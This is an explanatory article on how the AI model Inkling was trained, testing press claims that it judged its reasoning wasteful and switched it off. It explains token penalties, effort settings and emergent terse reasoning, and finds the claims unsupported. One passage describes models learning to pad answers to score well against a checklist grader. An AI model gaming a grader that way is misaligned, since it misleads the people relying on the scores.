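# The reports that the AI model Inkling learned to curtail its own reasoning during training

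## What Inkling is and how a reasoning model is trained

Inkling is an AI language model that the US company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. Within weeks, several news outlets, including Brazil's *Exame*, reported that the model had judged long reasoning a waste of resources during its training and switched it off. In its launch announcement, the lab had written that the reasoning Inkling writes out before an answer became terser during a stage of training that penalized it for every piece of text it wrote. The lab did not say that the model chose to stop reasoning, and the released model still reasons in writing.

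Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded the company in February 2025 with other former OpenAI employees. Ghaffary reported in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (2026) that the company earns its revenue from Tinker, a service for fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a narrower task), and does not aim to make money from Inkling itself. Axios, in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), described the release as a bet that businesses would rather have a model they can adapt than the smartest one. That helps explain why the launch announcement emphasizes Inkling's low running cost.

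Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 15 July 2026 and the licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone download the model, change it and use it commercially. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. The lab describes it as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The lab has since announced a second generation, in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) on 5 November and *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) on 20 November. The press reports are about the July model.

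### Tokens, weights and written reasoning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the calculation again. Inkling writes every answer this way, one token at a time.

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers used in this calculation, which IBM describes as numerical settings that a model learns during training. IBM explains that Inkling's design sends each input to the parts of the model best suited to it, so the model uses only 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters at a time. Training adjusts the weights but ordinary use does not, so two people who put questions to the same copy of Inkling get answers calculated with the same numbers.

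A reasoning model writes working text, which researchers call the chain of thought, before its final answer. This helps because the model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, and many problems need more steps than it can do for one token. For example, a model that answers 17 × 23 immediately has to work out the product within the few tokens of the answer. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, it can use those partial results and only has to add them. On harder problems, the model can also use the chain of thought to check a result or try a second method.

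Each of those extra tokens takes computing time, which costs money. Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, asked Inkling the same question about a supplement label at three settings for how much it reasons. According to *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), the model used 1,893 tokens at the medium setting, 2,367 at the high one and 3,688 at the maximum, and answered correctly each time. Artificial Analysis, in *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)*, lists a price of $4.05 per million output tokens and a speed of about 195 tokens per second. At those rates, the shortest answer would cost about 0.8 cents and take ten seconds to write, and the longest would cost about 1.5 cents and take nineteen. A million such questions would cost roughly $7,700 at the medium setting and $14,900 at the maximum.

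Longer reasoning can help, though. On another question in the same trial, about the figures in an infographic, Inkling gave a wrong answer after 1,378 tokens at the medium setting and a right one after 3,859 at the high setting. At the maximum setting, it ran past a limit of 6,000 tokens. These few informal trials can't measure how much longer reasoning improves answers, but they illustrate the tradeoff developers face between accuracy and token use, and why a company selling a model for heavy use would want it to reach the same answers in fewer tokens.

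### The stages of Inkling's training

Inkling's training began with pretraining on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. For text, a program runs the model on a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make the actual token a little more probable. Repeated at this scale, the procedure gives a model most of its command of language and its knowledge of facts. Pretraining alone does not make a model a dependable assistant, because the model learns to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation may not answer the question in the text.

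The next stage was a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example inputs paired with the outputs it should produce. Thinking Machines Lab used synthetic examples written by open-weights models, and named one of these models, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The stage used a small fraction of the computing power that the lab spent after pretraining, and was meant to give the following stage a workable start. Inkling's earliest habits of written reasoning may therefore come partly from models that other companies had trained. It is hard to tell how much, because the announcement does not give the dataset's size or contents.

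Not every developer includes such a stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on supervised examples.

Most of the computing power used after pretraining went into reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker documentation page *Reinforcement Learning* defines this as learning from trial and error. The developer supplies problems and a way of scoring answers, but no example answers to copy. Inkling's problems covered mathematics, programming, the use of software tools, images, audio, conversation and safety. The lab ran more than 30 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, in two long continuous runs. Over that period, Inkling's score on a set of reasoning tests kept out of the training rose "log-linearly", which means that each time the amount of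 training was multiplied by the same factor, the score rose by about the same amount. The style of Inkling's chain of thought changed during this stage.

Almost all of this account comes from the lab. Sebastian Raschka, who published an independent analysis of Inkling's design, gives the same order of stages and attributes the count of 30 million rollouts to the release. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Inkling* (2026), found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from US labs and the document on training data nearly empty. Because the weights are open, anyone with enough hardware can test how the finished Inkling reasons, but the lab did not release earlier versions with it, so outsiders cannot observe how its reasoning style changed during training.

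### One step of reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines Lab has not published the code that trained Inkling, but its *Tutorial 04* gives customers a working example of the same kind of training that is short enough to follow from beginning to end. The example trains Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on school mathematics problems.

A step starts with 16 problems. The model attempts each one eight times, which makes 128 rollouts. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model calculates. A short function then looks for the number the model marked as its final answer and compares it with the correct one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

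Next the program compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose two of the eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The program changes the weights slightly to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. It then repeats the process with the new weights on the next 16 problems.

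If all eight attempts receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the program skips the group, because comparing the attempts gives no information about what works better. This happened often in the tutorial's run. In the first step, only 9 of the 128 attempts were right, and the model failed all eight attempts on 9 of the 16 problems. A supervised stage beforehand is useful because this kind of reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally.

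A single step improves the model very little. After ten steps, the tutorial's model got 10 of 128 attempts right, up from 9. Large training runs depend on many steps and longer attempts. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs for each question and allowed each output up to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later in the run. Thinking Machines Lab has not given the equivalent figures for Inkling. It describes the training as asynchronous, which generally means that the system keeps producing new rollouts while it updates the weights on earlier ones.

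In the tutorial, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. The program does not work out which sentence of the reasoning led to the right answer, so it makes the whole text more probable, including its wording. This matters for the reports about Inkling because if the better-scoring attempts tend to share a stylistic habit, that habit becomes more common over thousands of steps, even if nobody designed the reward to encourage it.

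### What the engineers do and what the model does

In the tutorial, a person wrote the function that gives 1 or 0. People also chose the problems, the number of attempts and the size of each change to the weights. The training program calculates the advantages and carries out the update. The model only produces text when the program runs it. The score isn't in the text the model reads, because the program attaches it to each attempt after the attempt is finished. The model never reviews its past attempts to select a change to itself during this procedure.

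Inkling's rewards involved more than checking a number. For questions about future events, Thinking Machines Lab used scoring rules under which a model does best by giving its honest probability. For open-ended answers, it used two automated graders. One checked each response against a list of things a good answer should contain, and the other searched the web to verify the response's factual claims. For short factual questions, answering raised the expected reward only when the model was likely to be right, so "I don't know" was the better reply in doubtful cases. The lab also lowered the reward with each token the model generated. In setting these rewards, the lab's staff decided what should count as a good result.

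Choosing a reward does not fully determine the behaviour a model learns. The lab gives an example in its account of the first grader. A model can score well against a checklist by listing many plausible facts, some of which may match, and the second grader works against this by penalising claims that fail the check. No engineer wants padded answers, and the model needs no plan to produce them. Padding spreads because padded answers score higher and each update makes higher-scoring text more probable. "Learned" is the normal technical word for this kind of change, and it fits Inkling's terser reasoning equally well. The press reports went further by claiming that the model judged its reasoning to be wasteful and switched it off, but the training procedure has no step that corresponds to either.

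## What Exame, Russian media and other outlets reported

In July and August 2026, the Brazilian business magazine *Exame* and some Russian outlets reported that Inkling had learned to retrain itself. It is unclear which outlet published the story first, or whether they shared a source.

The story combines four claims:

- Inkling retrained itself.
- It judged long reasoning to be wasteful.
- It switched that reasoning off.
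- This happened during its training.

These claims need separate checks because some could be true without the others. For example, a model could write shorter reasoning after training without having made any judgement about it.

### What the claims would mean

"Retrained itself" could mean several things. In a very loose sense, any model trained with reinforcement learning retrains itself, because the training program uses the model's own attempts to adjust its weights. A model could also run the training software itself when a person asks it to. In the most dramatic sense, a model decides unprompted that it should change and then changes its own weights. The story suggests this last meaning, because it describes the model reaching a conclusion about its reasoning and acting on it.

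Thinking Machines Lab did write in its launch announcement that it had asked Inkling to fine-tune itself, and that the model wrote and ran the training job. But the job was a demonstration that trained the model to answer without using the letter "e", and it had nothing to do with the length of the model's reasoning.

The claim that Inkling judged long reasoning wasteful is harder to test. Shorter reasoning does not establish it, because the penalty on each token could have shortened the reasoning without any such judgement. Better evidence would be a chain of thought in which Inkling considered how many more tokens it would use by continuing and stopped for that reason. Even that would need careful interpretation, since a model can write a sentence about saving effort without that sentence causing what it does next. The announcement contains no example of such a judgement. The lab attributed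 the terser reasoning to efficiency.

It is much easier to check whether Inkling switched its reasoning off, because the weights are public. In the Hugging Face trial described above, Inkling used well over a thousand tokens on each question even at the medium setting. The lab describes a gradual change in style, in which the chain of thought lost some of its grammar but remained comprehensible. A model that leaves out articles and connecting words may still work through every step of a calculation.

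The lab observed the terser reasoning during reinforcement learning, but the self-fine-tuning demonstration used a model that had already been through that training. If the reports drew on the announcement, they seem to have combined two separate events into one.

### How other outlets covered the launch

None of the launch-day headlines from Fortune, Axios, SiliconANGLE and The Next Web mentioned a model that had retrained itself or stopped reasoning. Ghaffary, whose Bloomberg story Fortune carried, called Inkling versatile and efficient. Axios focused on customization. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (Wheatley, 2026) led with the fact that the weights were publicly available. At The Next Web, *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) presented the model as built for companies to fine-tune and said the lab admits it is not the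 best.

Two Chinese articles based on other newspapers' launch stories give more detail. 箫雨 (2026), in *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型*, summarized a Wall Street Journal report and wrote that the lab had aimed to balance cost and performance. The article attributes Inkling's lower cost to the small share of its parameters that are active at a time. It does not mention the self-fine-tuning demonstration or any change in how the model reasons.

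This is a different kind of efficiency from the one the *Exame* and Russian reports describe. Using fewer parameters at a time reduces the computing needed for each token, while terser reasoning reduces the number of tokens. The lab's engineers fixed the number of active parameters when they designed the model, and reinforcement learning did not change it. A news story could accurately call Inkling efficient without referring to its reasoning.

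*前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, by 董 for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, drew on a Financial Times report and focused mainly on Inkling's use of work by Chinese AI companies. The lab used training data from Kimi K2.5 and based much of the architecture on DeepSeek-V3. The article also quoted the lab's complaint that most AI tools are trained in a few places and then left unchanged, when their users should be able to shape them. In this account, users change Inkling after its release by fine-tuning it for their own work.

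At least one Russian outlet also covered the Inkling models more conventionally. On 31 July, the technology site iXBT published Darth Sahara's (2026) *Thinking Machines Lab выпустила открытую Inkling-Small*, about the release of a smaller model. According to the headline, Inkling-Small is stronger than the larger version at a third of the load, a reference to its 12 billion active parameters. The summary below it made the more careful claim that the smaller model had done better in key tests.

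The lab reported that an earlier preview of Inkling-Small scored 88.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 87.2% for Inkling. But on SimpleQA Verified, which tests short factual answers, the preview scored 20.9% against Inkling's 43.9%. The lab credited the smaller model's strong results to improvements it had made to the pretraining data and method.

An undated blog post, *The AI That Can Re-Write Its Own Brain*, is closer to the self-retraining story. Its title makes the ability to fine-tune a model sound like the model's independent control over its own mind. The post also criticizes general-purpose models as often too demanding to run efficiently at scale. It is weak evidence about what Inkling did, but it shows that the idea of a self-modifying model was circulating outside the reports in *Exame* and the Russian media.

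The lab's announcement may have made the two events easy to confuse. The sentence about Inkling fine-tuning itself appears near the top, and the passage about terser reasoning comes much later, in the account of training. The lab does not connect them. The story may have arisen when a writer condensed the announcement into a few lines and linked the two.

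## How Inkling was trained to reason more or less on request

Thinking Machines Lab wanted users to be able to trade accuracy against cost, so it trained Inkling to respond to a setting called thinking effort. According to the launch announcement, the lab varied both the effort level in the system message, an instruction that comes before the conversation, and how much each token the model wrote reduced its reward. This made Inkling use different numbers of tokens across training samples, and it learned to reason at greater or lesser length depending on the effort level.

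A little arithmetic is enough to see how the per-token cost affects the length of a model's reasoning.

### How a cost per token favours long or short reasoning

The simplest reward of this kind is:

reward = task score − c × tokens

The task score could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the penalty for each token. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, thinks the lab's reward probably had roughly this form, with a larger penalty at low effort levels and a smaller one at high levels. The lab has not disclosed its formula, the size of the penalties, or whether the short supervised stage before reinforcement learning already included effort levels.

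Suppose a model has two ways of approaching a certain kind of problem. The long approach takes 4,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, and the short approach takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The average reward for each approach depends on c:

| Cost per token (c) | Long approach | Short approach | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Long |
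| 0.00001 | 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86 | 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 | Long |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | Short |

The long approach uses 3,000 more tokens and adds 0.10 to the success rate, so the two approaches have the same average reward when c is 0.10 ÷ 3,000, or about 0.000033. Training makes the long approach more common when c is lower than this and the short one more common when c is higher, even though the model then gets more answers wrong.

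The break-even point is different for every problem, so a per-token penalty doesn't push every chain of thought towards the same length. On an easy question, the short approach might succeed 99% of the time and the long one 99.5%, in which case the long approach is better only if c is below about 0.0000017. On a hard question, the success rates might be 10% and 60%, and the long approach is better as long as c is below about 0.00017. If c were 0.0001, the model would therefore do best by reasoning briefly about the easy question and at length about the hard one.

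A high enough penalty per token can remove reasoning altogether. Suppose the model can also answer the original problem immediately, using 50 tokens and getting it right 30% of the time. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the average reward is 0.25 for the immediate answer, −0.20 for the short approach and −3.10 for the long approach. Training with that penalty would teach the model to answer without reasoning, and the model would not have to judge that reasoning was wasteful.

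### How the model learns what the effort level means

The text that the model reads doesn't include the penalty for longer reasoning or any other part of the score. If the lab had varied only this penalty, Inkling could not have told whether it was high or low in a given rollout, and could have learned only a compromise between long and short reasoning.

The system message solves this problem by including a number that corresponds to the length penalty. Shorter rollouts tend to score better when the number is low, and longer ones can score better when it is high. Training makes each kind of reasoning more likely in its own context, with a single set of weights for both. The penalty no longer applies after training, but the number still affects the probabilities of the tokens that follow it, as other text in a prompt does.

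The group comparison in the lab's Tinker tutorial shows what one update might look like. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem at the same effort level and all are right, but four take 1,000 tokens and four take 4,000. Without a per-token penalty, every attempt scores 1, every advantage is zero and the program skips the group. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the short attempts score 0.9 and the long ones 0.6. The average is 0.75, so the short attempts have an advantage of +0.15 and the long ones −0.15, and the update makes the short attempts more probable. With a penalty of 0.00001, the advantages are a tenth as large.

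Training on a problem the model already solves every time can therefore keep shortening its reasoning. The model can save tokens by leaving out steps or by wording each step more briefly, as Inkling came to do. The lab has not said whether it compared Inkling's attempts in groups, so the example shows how a token penalty can work but may not match Inkling's training exactly.

Developers can also teach effort levels through supervised fine-tuning by labelling each example answer with an effort level. According to Raschka, Inkling learned effort levels mainly through reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to write out what low-effort reasoning should look like.

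### The control in the released model

Thinking Machines Lab's *Thinking effort*, a page in the documentation for Tinker, explains how to use the control. The effort level can be any number from 0.0 up to but not including 1.0, and the lab suggests six presets as starting points:

| Preset | Effort level |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0 |
| minimal | 0.01 |
| low | 0.3 |
| medium | 0.6 |
| high (default) | 0.9 |
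| xhigh | 0.99 |

If a user does not choose a level, the lab's software uses 0.9, near the top of the range. The software inserts the system message containing the effort level, and the lab tells users not to add one by hand. OpenAI's open-weights gpt-oss models also take their effort level from the system message, but as the word "low", "medium" or "high".

The preset names don't mean the same thing everywhere. Hugging Face lists medium as 0.7, while the lab's documentation lists it as 0.6, and Hugging Face's software also accepts an option called "max". The lab cautions that other services may attach different numbers to the names, so two people who report results for Inkling "at medium effort" may have used different settings.

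An effort level also differs from a token limit. A limit cuts the model off at a set number of tokens, whether or not it has finished, so the user has to guess in advance how many tokens the question needs. An effort level doesn't require that guess, but its effect is less predictable. According to Thinking Machines Lab, higher values generally encourage more reasoning, but any single response may not be longer or more accurate, and the lab recommends comparing several samples before drawing conclusions. The two settings are independent, so a user who raises the effort level may also have to raise the limit to keep the answer from being cut short.

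An effort level of 0.0, or "none", "conditions the model toward no reasoning", in the lab's words, but does not enforce it. Reasoning becomes unlikely, but Inkling may still write some. Other developers offer a stricter switch. With Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the software can put an empty reasoning section at the start of the response, so that the model continues directly with its answer. Raschka calls this a "hard" switch.

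Thinking Machines Lab has kept variable effort in its newer models and lists it among the features of Inkling 2 Small, which came out in November.

### Who decides how long Inkling reasons

With Inkling, the person or program that sends the request chooses the effort level. The term "adaptive reasoning" better fits a system that estimates how much reasoning a question warrants and sets the amount itself. OpenAI tried this with an automatic mode for GPT-5. Raschka, who would like effort selection to become more automatic, calls that attempt "probably more miss than hit" and could no longer find the mode in the interface. Raschka expects effort to remain an explicit setting in the near future, although the software around a model may increasingly choose the level for the user.

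Inkling does adapt in a more limited sense, because the length of its reasoning varies between questions at the same effort level. In Hugging Face's trial with five questions about images, Inkling used between 1,117 and 1,893 tokens at medium effort and between 2,129 and 3,859 at high effort. Its token use varied more on questions about audio recordings. At medium effort, it used 136 tokens to identify a speaker's likely profession and 555 to assess a logical argument.

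This would be expected from the per-token penalty, since extra tokens raise the reward on hard questions and lower it on easy ones. The reasoning ends when the software picks a token that ends it, and training has changed how probable that token is at each point in the text, so Inkling does not need to set a length before it starts.

A higher effort level sometimes produced less text. On a bar exam question, Inkling used 2,137 tokens at high effort and 1,676 at the maximum. On an audio question that involved counting objects, it used 233 at medium and 161 at the maximum. Hugging Face listed only one count for each question and setting, so chance may well explain these reversals.

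The amount Inkling thinks varies between effort levels because the user changes the setting, and within a level because of training in which the lab set the penalties. In neither case does the model change its own settings or weights, though both kinds of variation could lead a reporter to write that Inkling "decides" how much to think.

### How many tokens Inkling uses

To measure the effect of the control, Thinking Machines Lab ran Inkling on three benchmarks at effort levels from 0.2 to 0.99 and plotted its scores against the average number of tokens it generated. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests programming tasks carried out through a computer's command line, Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult academic questions, and IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions precisely. Each competing model appears as a single point, at its default settings. According to the chart's caption,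 the results on Humanity's Last Exam come from an earlier version of Inkling and are slightly lower than those of the released model.

Thinking Machines Lab's main efficiency claim is that Inkling matched the Terminal-Bench score of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weights model from NVIDIA, with about one third as many tokens. In the lab's model card, Inkling scores 63.8% at effort 0.99 and Nemotron 56.4%, so Inkling presumably matched Nemotron at a lower effort level. Users who are satisfied with Nemotron's accuracy could therefore use Inkling to get it with fewer tokens.

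The comparison favours Inkling, however, because the lab could pick the best point on a whole curve for Inkling but had only one point for Nemotron, which also has a medium-effort mode that uses fewer tokens. In a separate analysis of the release, Raschka calls the one-third figure useful but notes that Inkling's Terminal-Bench result comes from the lab's internal testing software, while several of the competing scores come from external reports. This makes small differences between scores hard to interpret. Fewer tokens don't automatically mean a faster answer either, and Raschka would want both models tested on the same hardware and software settings before comparing their speed.

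The other two benchmarks are less striking. At effort 0.99, Inkling scores 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam against Nemotron's 26.6%, but on IFBench it scores 79.8% against 81.4%. Inkling's advantage in tokens also shrinks on some other tests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the announcement of the smaller model's full release, includes average token counts for several models on tests of work-related tasks, with the Inkling models at their maximum effort:

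| Benchmark | Inkling's score | Inkling's tokens per task | Nemotron 3 Ultra's score | Nemotron 3 Ultra's tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1238 | 28,600 | 1164 | 27,200 |
| τ³-Banking | 23.7% | 8,400 | 13.8% | 9,500 |
| AA-Briefcase | 839 | 52,200 | 870 | 47,500 |

On AA-Briefcase, Inkling used more tokens than Nemotron and scored lower. On GDPval-AA, it scored higher but used slightly more tokens. These results are consistent with the Terminal-Bench figure of "one third of the tokens", which compares the two models at equal scores. But they show that the figure doesn't describe how much Inkling writes in general.

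Independent token counts support a more modest version of the lab's claim. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) reports that Inkling used an average of 25,000 output tokens per task on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That is 32% to 42% fewer than three Chinese models: GLM-5.2 used 43,000, Kimi K2.6 used 38,000 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used 37,000. However, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were running at their maximum settings, and GLM-5.2 scores higher on some tests, including Terminal-Bench, where its 82.7% is almost 19 percentage points above Inkling's score.

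A model can also need less computation without writing less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Inkling-Small averaged about 24,000 tokens per task, almost the same as Inkling. The lab estimates the computation for a response by multiplying the number of tokens by twice the number of active parameters. By that formula, Inkling-Small needs about 28% as much computation as Inkling.

The best independent evidence that the effort control works comes from later tests by Artificial Analysis, which ran Inkling at two settings on the whole of a newer version of the index. Scores on this version are not comparable with those from July. At high (0.9), the model generated 38.3 million tokens, took an average of 3.8 minutes per task and scored 11. At xhigh (0.99), it generated 80.3 million tokens, took 9.0 minutes per task and scored 12. The weights were the same, so changing the effort setting more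 than doubled the amount of text. The score rose by only one point, which may be why the lab made high the default.

Even at xhigh, Inkling wrote fewer tokens (80 million) than the median for open-weights models of similar size (104 million). That is still a lot of text, so the claim that it had stopped reasoning seems doubtful.

### Whether Inkling switched its reasoning off

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that offers access to Inkling, writes in its documentation that the released model "reasons by default". The documentation includes sample responses with the reasoning visible. In one of them, the user enters the beginning of a sentence about the capital of France. Inkling first writes that this is a simple factual question and that the answer is Paris, then gives the answer. The whole response is 41 tokens long.

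In another of Cloudflare's samples, Inkling works out 17 × 23 at high effort. It first adds 340 and 51, as in the example at the beginning of this account, then finds the product in two other ways, treating 23 as 25 − 2 and 17 as 20 − 3. The response is 155 tokens long and, if anything, contains more reasoning than the problem needs.

Thinking Machines Lab ran all of the benchmarks in its announcement at effort 0.99, the preset that tells Inkling to reason the most. This is further evidence that Inkling could still reason at length and benefit from it, because the lab would otherwise have had little reason to test it that way.

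Inkling still produces some text before its answer at much lower effort levels. Hugging Face set the effort to 0.1 for three simple questions about audio recordings, and the responses were 105 to 130 tokens long, including the answers. On a harder audio question about a logical argument, Inkling failed at the lowest setting with 275 tokens and succeeded at medium with 555. Hugging Face concluded that higher effort helped the model reason about a recording but did not help it hear what was said.

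Benchmark results also suggest that Inkling still depends on reasoning. On NC-Bench, a small independent benchmark, it scores 90.78% overall with reasoning and 73.96% without. Most of the difference comes from particular kinds of task, such as tool use, where the score falls from 100% to 56.68% without reasoning, and language, where it falls from 95.61% to 76.49%. Creative writing scores are almost the same, at 80.19% with reasoning and 80.27% without. One benchmark of this size can't measure precisely how much reasoning helps, but a gap of almost 17 points is hard to reconcile with the idea that Inkling's reasoning was a waste of resources.

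A user can turn Inkling's reasoning off, or nearly off, by setting the effort level to "none". The model then tends to answer directly, and it resumes reasoning when the user raises the level. It does this because the lab trained it to respond to effort levels. A reporter who knew only that Inkling has a "none" setting might have mistaken it for something the model did to itself, although there is no direct evidence that the story began this way.

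These tests of the finished model don't rule out that Inkling stopped reasoning for a time during training and later started again. But this is unlikely if, as the lab reports, its scores on reasoning tests improved throughout reinforcement learning. The lab also published an excerpt of Inkling's chain of thought from late in that training, in which the model still works through a physics problem, in clipped sentences with some of the grammar missing.

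## How Inkling's written reasoning became terser during training

Inkling developed this clipped style gradually, during reinforcement learning. In the part of its launch announcement closest to the press reports, Thinking Machines Lab describes "an emergent shift in the reasoning style". Researchers call a behaviour emergent when it develops during training without anyone specifying it. The chain of thought became more concise, "dropping grammatical overhead while remaining comprehensible", but the final response was unaffected. The lab adds that the change "wasn't targeted by the reward" and that "efficiency alone drove the compression".

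The lab illustrates the change with Inkling's reasoning on one maths problem at different points in training. A single example can show the new style, but not how common it became or how many tokens it saved.

The reports were right that Inkling's reasoning changed during training. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter that collected reactions to the launch, cites John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab, who wrote that in mid-January a small team began building the training in coding, reasoning and tool use. The style therefore changed between then and the release in July.

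### What the model left out

The documentation for one of Thinking Machines Lab's training recipes includes a sample of terse reasoning by a different model. The model has to convert the point (0, 3) into polar coordinates, which give a point's distance r from the origin and its angle θ. For the distance, it writes only "r = sqrt(0^2+3^2)=3". A wordier model might have written: "To find r, we take the square root of the sum of the squares of x and y, which gives us 3." That is 22 words for the same calculation, and a reader who knows the notation learns nothing more from them. (The sample doesn't show how this model wrote before its training, so it illustrates the style without showing what caused it.)

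The model can leave out phrases such as "we can see that" more easily than the 3, because it needs the 3 for its final answer and the phrases contain no results that it needs later. A model can therefore drop much of the grammar from its written reasoning and still carry out the same calculation.

Some small words matter, however. Leaving out "unless" or "only" can reverse the meaning of a condition, and leaving out pronouns can make it unclear which quantity a sentence is about. Training discourages such omissions when they lead to wrong answers, because the reward falls, but omissions that confuse only a human reader don't change the reward.

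The released model still seems to work through problems in stages. When Hugging Face tested it on questions about images, its chain of thought usually transcribed the text in the image, described the problem, evaluated each possible answer and then chose one. The tests covered only a handful of questions, but they fit the lab's description that the model dropped words from its reasoning while keeping the steps.

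### Whether the reward targeted terseness

The lab says the reward did not target terser reasoning. This seems at first to contradict the same part of its announcement, which describes a per-token penalty that made shorter rollouts score better than longer ones with the same result.

The two statements are consistent if "this" refers to the style. The lab rewarded Inkling for using fewer tokens but did not specify how it should save them. Inkling could have tried one method instead of two, skipped a check, stopped sooner or replaced sentences with symbols. As far as the lab has disclosed, the reward contained no term for grammar, so omitting "the" counted as much as omitting one token of a check.

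Telegrams are a familiar example of the same effect. Telegraph companies charged by the word, and customers left out articles and pronouns. The companies had no rule about grammar, but their prices made short messages cheaper, and those words were the easiest to do without. (Customers did know the price and chose their words accordingly, which Inkling did not need to do.)

"Wasn't targeted" could still mislead a reader who missed the sentence about the per-token cost. The lab had set up a training process that favoured brevity, so shorter reasoning is unsurprising. The emergent part is how Inkling shortened it.

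The lab does not explain why the final response was unaffected. It may have applied the token penalty only to the reasoning. The automated graders may also have marked down answers that were too clipped to follow. The lab describes no grader for the wording of the chain of thought, so Inkling could drop grammar there without losing marks. It is also unclear whether "unaffected" refers to the style of the answers, their accuracy or both.

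### Why terse wording scores better

In the earlier example, the short approach succeeded less often than the long one, so the better choice depended on the size of the token cost. Terse wording, by contrast, can save tokens without changing the method.

Suppose a model can solve a problem by the same steps in full sentences or in clipped ones, and succeeds 80% of the time either way. Full sentences take 1,000 tokens and clipped ones take 700. It could also write in clipped sentences and leave out a final check, which saves another 100 tokens but lowers its success rate to 70%. (The lab has not published figures like these, so the numbers are only an illustration.) The average reward is again the success rate minus the cost of the tokens:

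| Way of reasoning | Tokens | Success rate | No token cost | Cost of 0.0001 | Cost of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 1,000 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 | −1.20 |
| Clipped sentences, same steps | 700 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.73 | −0.60 |
| Clipped sentences, no final check | 600 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.50 |

With no token penalty, the first two have the same average reward, so training favours neither. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, clipped sentences score 0.03 higher because they use 300 fewer tokens. They do better at any penalty above zero.

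Skipping the check is worthwhile only if the penalty is above 0.001 per token, since the model gives up 10 percentage points of accuracy to save 100 tokens. Training with a moderate penalty can therefore remove spare words but keep useful steps. If the lab used moderate penalties for most of the training, this would explain why Inkling lost grammar but kept its reasoning.

The assumption that both styles succeed equally often may be slightly wrong. A model does some calculation for every token it writes, so even an uninformative word might occasionally help. But with a penalty of 0.0001 per token, full sentences would have to raise the success rate by more than three percentage points to make up for their extra 300 tokens.

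### How the style spreads

A gain of 0.03 is small compared with the difference in score between a right answer and a wrong one. In the example above, a wordy attempt that succeeds scores 0.90 and a terse attempt that fails scores −0.07. An update based on those two attempts would make the wordy style more probable, even though the terse style scores higher on average.

These accidents balance out over many attempts. With a success rate of 80%, the 0.03 advantage would be twice as large as the typical variation due to chance after about 1,400 attempts in each style. Inkling's training included more than 30 million rollouts, so even a slight advantage could affect how the model wrote.

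The effect also compounds. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts are terse at first, and that each update raises the odds of a terse attempt by 1%. After about 460 updates, half of the attempts are terse. After about 920, 99% are. Real updates are much less regular, and an attempt can be partly terse, because the model can leave out one kind of word while still writing another. But the example shows how a rare habit can become the normal one without any single update making much difference.

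The terse style can arise from chance variation among the model's attempts. Some attempts contain fewer connecting words than others, and when those score better, the next set of attempts is slightly terser on average. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, a habit it learns on algebra can also appear in its reasoning about programming.

Human languages can lose grammar without anyone deciding that they should. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen compares terse machine reasoning to the way English speakers shortened "going to" to "gonna". Old English had more than a dozen forms of "the", and its nouns and verbs had complex endings that marked their role in the sentence. Speakers mumbled the unstressed endings when the meaning was clear without them. Many small savings like these can add up to a large change in style. The comparison is imperfect because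 speakers save themselves effort, while Inkling's savings mattered only because the lab's scoring rewarded them.

### Whether Inkling judged its reasoning to be a waste

During training, the lab's scoring weighed the length of Inkling's reasoning against what it achieved, so the model did not need to judge which words were worth keeping.

The effort level gave Inkling some information related to the cost, but didn't indicate which parts of its reasoning were useful. Inkling could also learn to respond to the effort level without drawing any conclusion about efficiency.

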